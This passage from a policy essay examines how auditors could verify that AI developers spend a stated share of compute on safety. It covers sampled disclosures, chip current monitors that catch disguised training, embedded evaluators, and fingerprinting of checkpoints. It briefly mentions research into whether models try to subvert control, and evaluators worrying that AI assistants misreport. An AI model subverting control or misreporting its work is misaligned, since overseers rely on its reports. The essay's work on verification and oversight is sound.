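Each disclosure would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random by the company in proportion to the compute they used. If mislabelled capability work accounted for a tenth of the compute in that category, the chance that a disclosure would include none of it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If it accounted for 2 percent, that chance would be 55 percent for a single disclosure but only about 5 percent for five in a row. These odds assume that a reader can recognise capability work from the company's description of it. The draw would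 also favour large jobs, so it would often include a full set of autoencoders but almost never a job as small as a few probes.

Finally, a third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

### How a disclosure could mislead

A company could leave compute out of the database or put work in the wrong category. The missing compute might belong to a partner, or the company might use another developer's models for research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a 2025 paper on how regulators should measure AI projects, recommends that developers count all the compute a project used upstream of the final system. Larsen and Dean want companies to state that they are not moving capability work to outside compute.

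Executives could deceive the auditor, or a group of employees could deceive the executives. Larsen and Dean expect a formal disclosure to reduce the second risk, because a chief executive and board who might be punished for a false statement would check the figures themselves.

Hiding compute distorts a reported safety share much less than labelling capability work as safety. If a company reports that 6 percent of its compute went to safety but has hidden 6 percent of its total compute, the true share is still about 5.6 percent. If the 6 percent it reported was actually capability work, the true share is zero. An auditor of a safety minimum should therefore spend most of its time checking the jobs that the company counts as safety.

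### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. They based this figure on reasoning about how companies might evade an audit and what would stop them, not on a trial, and they have limited confidence in the proposal's details.

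An error of that size is acceptable for the cap they have in mind. If a company reported that capability research had fallen from 66 to 20 percent of its compute, and the true figure was 26, most of the reduction would still be real. Most of a reported 25 percent safety share would also be real, since the true share would be at least 19 percent. But a reported share of 6 percent could be entirely error. Mid-run analysis takes even less compute. In the earlier illustration it takes 1.2 percent of research compute, or about 0.8 percent of all compute if research takes 68 percent, and the possible error is seven times as large.

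That comparison makes the audit look somewhat harder than it is, because a minimum is easier to check than a cap. An auditor checking a cap has to establish that the company did no further capability research anywhere, and the company has a strong incentive to hide any it did. With a minimum, the auditor can ask to see the safety work. A developer that had spent 6 percent would want to show the jobs, and the auditor could examine all of them instead of a sample. The total would remain uncertain, but moderate errors in it do little harm.

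### Evidence from chips and cloud companies

Outsiders can already estimate a company's total compute without its job records. Under Epoch AI's range for OpenAI at the end of 2025, for example, a safety team with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have between 4.6 and 8 percent of the company's compute. An estimate like this is accurate enough to expose a company that hides half its chips, but not one that hides a tenth.

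The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic have bills showing how many chips each customer occupied and when. An auditor could use these bills to confirm each customer's total compute use without learning anything about its models. However, these suppliers are not fully independent, because Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Google and Meta run much of their AI work in their own data centres, so an auditor would have no outside supplier to ask about that work.

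Monitoring the chips themselves could show more. In an influential 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough records to prove which training run produced those weights. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify at once or in the near future.

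Newer work tries to identify what a chip is doing without the operator's help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a chip with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, then trained a model only on the permitted activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing training, even when the operator used one of five methods to disguise it. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

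The method depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model while making the recording, the monitor could fail to detect later training.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which would come to about 136,000 a day across 50,000 chips if each chip had its own monitor with the same settings. The larger difficulty for a safety share is that chip monitoring gives good evidence of hidden compute but poor evidence of what it was used for. Current readings differ between training and inference, not between safety and capability research. A team training sparse autoencoders would probably set off the alarm, while a capability experiment that only ran existing models might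 not.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who can read the code and question the researchers is much better able to judge what a job was for. Embedded evaluators have started to get this kind of access, though none of the published arrangements is an audit of compute.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot make public, and offers evaluators access instead. An outsider who wanted to check a safety share would therefore depend on what the evaluators could say about this closely guarded information.

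The first results suggest that outside evaluators may not be able to say much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say which conclusions depended on redacted information. METR had worked under weaker terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. The reviewers saw only the company's written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. Evaluators get better evidence when they have deeper access, but the company then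 has more to withhold.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms at length. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can sample relevant checkpoints from it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its own tools to monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is very close to mid-run analysis by an outside team, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

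The other two organisations have shorter or narrower assignments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to control them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

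Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that the team might not be able to reach a definite answer.

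In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo favours a design in which developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This would suit a safety share well. A developer could claim, for example, "We analysed thirteen checkpoints of this run, each within three days", and an evaluator could test that without deciding whether the company is safe overall.

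Auditors also need their own compute. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, some millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR relied on AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 in model fees, and that OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR still worried whether its AI assistants were reporting accurately. A database of every job at a frontier developer would be far larger. An auditor who had to ask the company for the compute to analyze it could be in the same position as a safety team that has to ask for chips.

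### Reports from staff

Almost everything the public knows about the compute that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team comes from people who worked there. Employees know which requests their managers refused and can notice when a project's label doesn't match its purpose. But Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the shortages began. Staff reports are more useful for deciding where to audit than for establishing what percentage of compute went to safety.

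California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations of the law to the authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If a company put a safety share in its framework under that law, breaking the promise could become a violation that these staff can report. The engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster probably knows most about what the chips were used for, but may not be protected. A law that created a safety share could extend the protection to anyone who handles the compute records.

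### Checking the analysis itself

None of this evidence establishes that a team examined a particular checkpoint in time to affect the run. A developer could prove this far more directly with cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the AI system they are using is the one the developer tested, and compares this with software whose components have published hashes.

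For mid-run analysis, the check could work like this:

1. Before the run, the developer gives the auditor a plan that lists the checkpoints it will analyse, the methods, and the deadline for each analysis.
2. When the developer saves a checkpoint, it sends the auditor the fingerprint on the same day. Each message includes the previous fingerprint, so the developer cannot insert or remove a checkpoint later.
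3. The analysis team files a dated report that includes the checkpoint's fingerprint, the test texts, the tools and the results. It also records what the training team decided to do.
4. After the reports are in, the auditor picks some checkpoints at random. The developer loads them on a secure machine, and the auditor confirms the fingerprints and repeats part of the analysis.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes much the same sequence for AI workloads in general, with signed hashes, random challenges and recomputation in a secure environment.

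Most of these steps take little compute. At 2 gigabytes a second, fingerprinting the 2-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier illustration takes about 17 minutes. Running a million tokens through the model and all 100 of its autoencoders takes about 50 H100-hours and would be enough to check whether the autoencoders work on that checkpoint and whether the reported features respond to the reported texts. The auditor should test the team's saved autoencoders rather than train new ones, because training a second set would take more than 2 million H100-hours and could produce different features. The repeated results may differ slightly from the originals unless the developer's software gives identical results every time, so the parties would need to agree on a tolerance in advance.

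The automated tests take so little compute that the auditor could run them on every checkpoint. Random selection matters more for slow work, such as having a reviewer recheck the suspicious features. The next table shows how likely a sample is to include at least one missing or invented analysis if the developer promised thirteen analyses.

| Analyses that did not take place | Auditor samples 2 | Auditor samples 4 | Auditor samples 6 |
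|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 13 | 15% | 31% | 46% |
| 3 of 13 | 42% | 71% | 88% |
| 6 of 13 | 73% | 95% | 99.6% |

*Illustrative figures. They assume that the auditor recognises a missing analysis whenever it samples one.*

The developer could still fingerprint a harmless substitute while training the real model elsewhere. To guard against this, the auditor could compare the last fingerprint with the released model and repeat a short stretch of training to check that one checkpoint leads towards the next. Repeating ten minutes of the illustrative run would take about 8,000 H100-hours, or eight hours on 1,000 chips. Training is harder to reproduce exactly than inference, so this test would show that two checkpoints are closely related, not that every number matches. It could also confirm a developer's report that it went back to an earlier checkpoint.

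Chip-hours show how much compute a team used, but not which model it studied or when. A dated fingerprint of the checkpoint and a dated report would identify the model and place the work between the two dates, because the team cannot have analysed the checkpoint before it existed or finished after filing the report. If the fingerprint is from March 1 and the report from March 4, the training team had the results within three days. If the report is from August and the run ended in June, the analysis came too late to influence training, however many chips it used. These records would not show whether the methods were good, so a blind test with planted flaws would be a useful addition.

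The auditor can't learn anything useful about the weights from the fingerprints, but could use their dates to work out how fast the run is progressing, so the developer might want the dates kept confidential until it releases the model. Repeating the analysis is more sensitive, because someone could use the activations and lists of features to work out how the developer trained the model. The auditor can work on the developer's premises and take away only the fingerprint comparison and the test scores.

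A pilot on Google's Gemini suggests that this is practical. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested the model without seeing its weights, and Google never saw AVERI's questions. The pilot relied partly on hardware that attests to what software it is running, and AVERI still had to trust Google, among others. Hidden questions would also be useful for testing checkpoints, because a developer could not prepare its results for them.

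Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for that trust further. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and later prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Reading a checkpoint's activations also requires running inference, so a similar proof might one day show that reported activations came from the fingerprinted weights without the auditor having to load those weights.

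### Consequences of a false statement

An auditor's finding matters more if someone can penalise the company for it. Larsen and Dean want companies to move their disclosures from the SB 53 framework to financial filings or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible.

| Where the developer makes the statement | Who can act if it is false | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary post | Journalists, customers, former staff | Bad publicity, and possibly a consumer-protection case |
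| Framework under SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Securities filing | US securities regulator, shareholders | Fines and damages, or prison for executives who knowingly certify false reports |
| Statute on compute shares | A regulator | Whatever penalties and inspection powers lawmakers choose |
| Agreement between states | Other governments | Protests, sanctions or withdrawal from the agreement |

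OpenAI made its 2023 pledge in a voluntary post, so it never had to publish the actual percentage. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption could protect a company in many disputes about what counts as safety work. It would be harder to use in defence of a report on a checkpoint that nobody had analysed.

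A single $1 million fine would not deter a company from skipping mid-run analysis, because the compute for it is worth about $18 million a year in the illustration. If the company repeated the false statement in a disclosure every two weeks, and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum fines would total $26 million a year. A company that thought it had an even chance of escaping detection would still expect to save money, since its expected fines would be at most $13 million.

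Securities law has much stronger penalties, and it already applies to Anthropic, which now has public shareholders. However, it protects investors, so a false statement has to be about something that would matter to them. A company that reported spending 6 percent of its compute on safety but spent 4 might argue that no investor would care. A false statement about whether it had examined a model for dangerous behaviour is more likely to matter to investors, since an accident could cost them a lot of money. Private companies do not file the same regular reports.

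A statute could avoid these gaps by requiring the records, giving auditors a right to see them, and setting a fine larger than the value of the missing compute. It could also make the analysis of each promised checkpoint a separate duty. If analyzing thirteen checkpoints costs $18 million, skipping one saves about $1.4 million. With a fine of $5 million for each missing analysis, a developer would pay about $1.7 million on average for each one it skipped, even if the auditor caught only one in three.

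An agreement between states would need the strongest evidence, because no court could compel a government to open its data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether each side can tell if the others are complying. The tools for checking this are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview whose writer disclaims expertise, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Governments could verify a shutdown that way but not a safety share, because the data centres would have to keep running and inspectors would have to tell safety work from other work.
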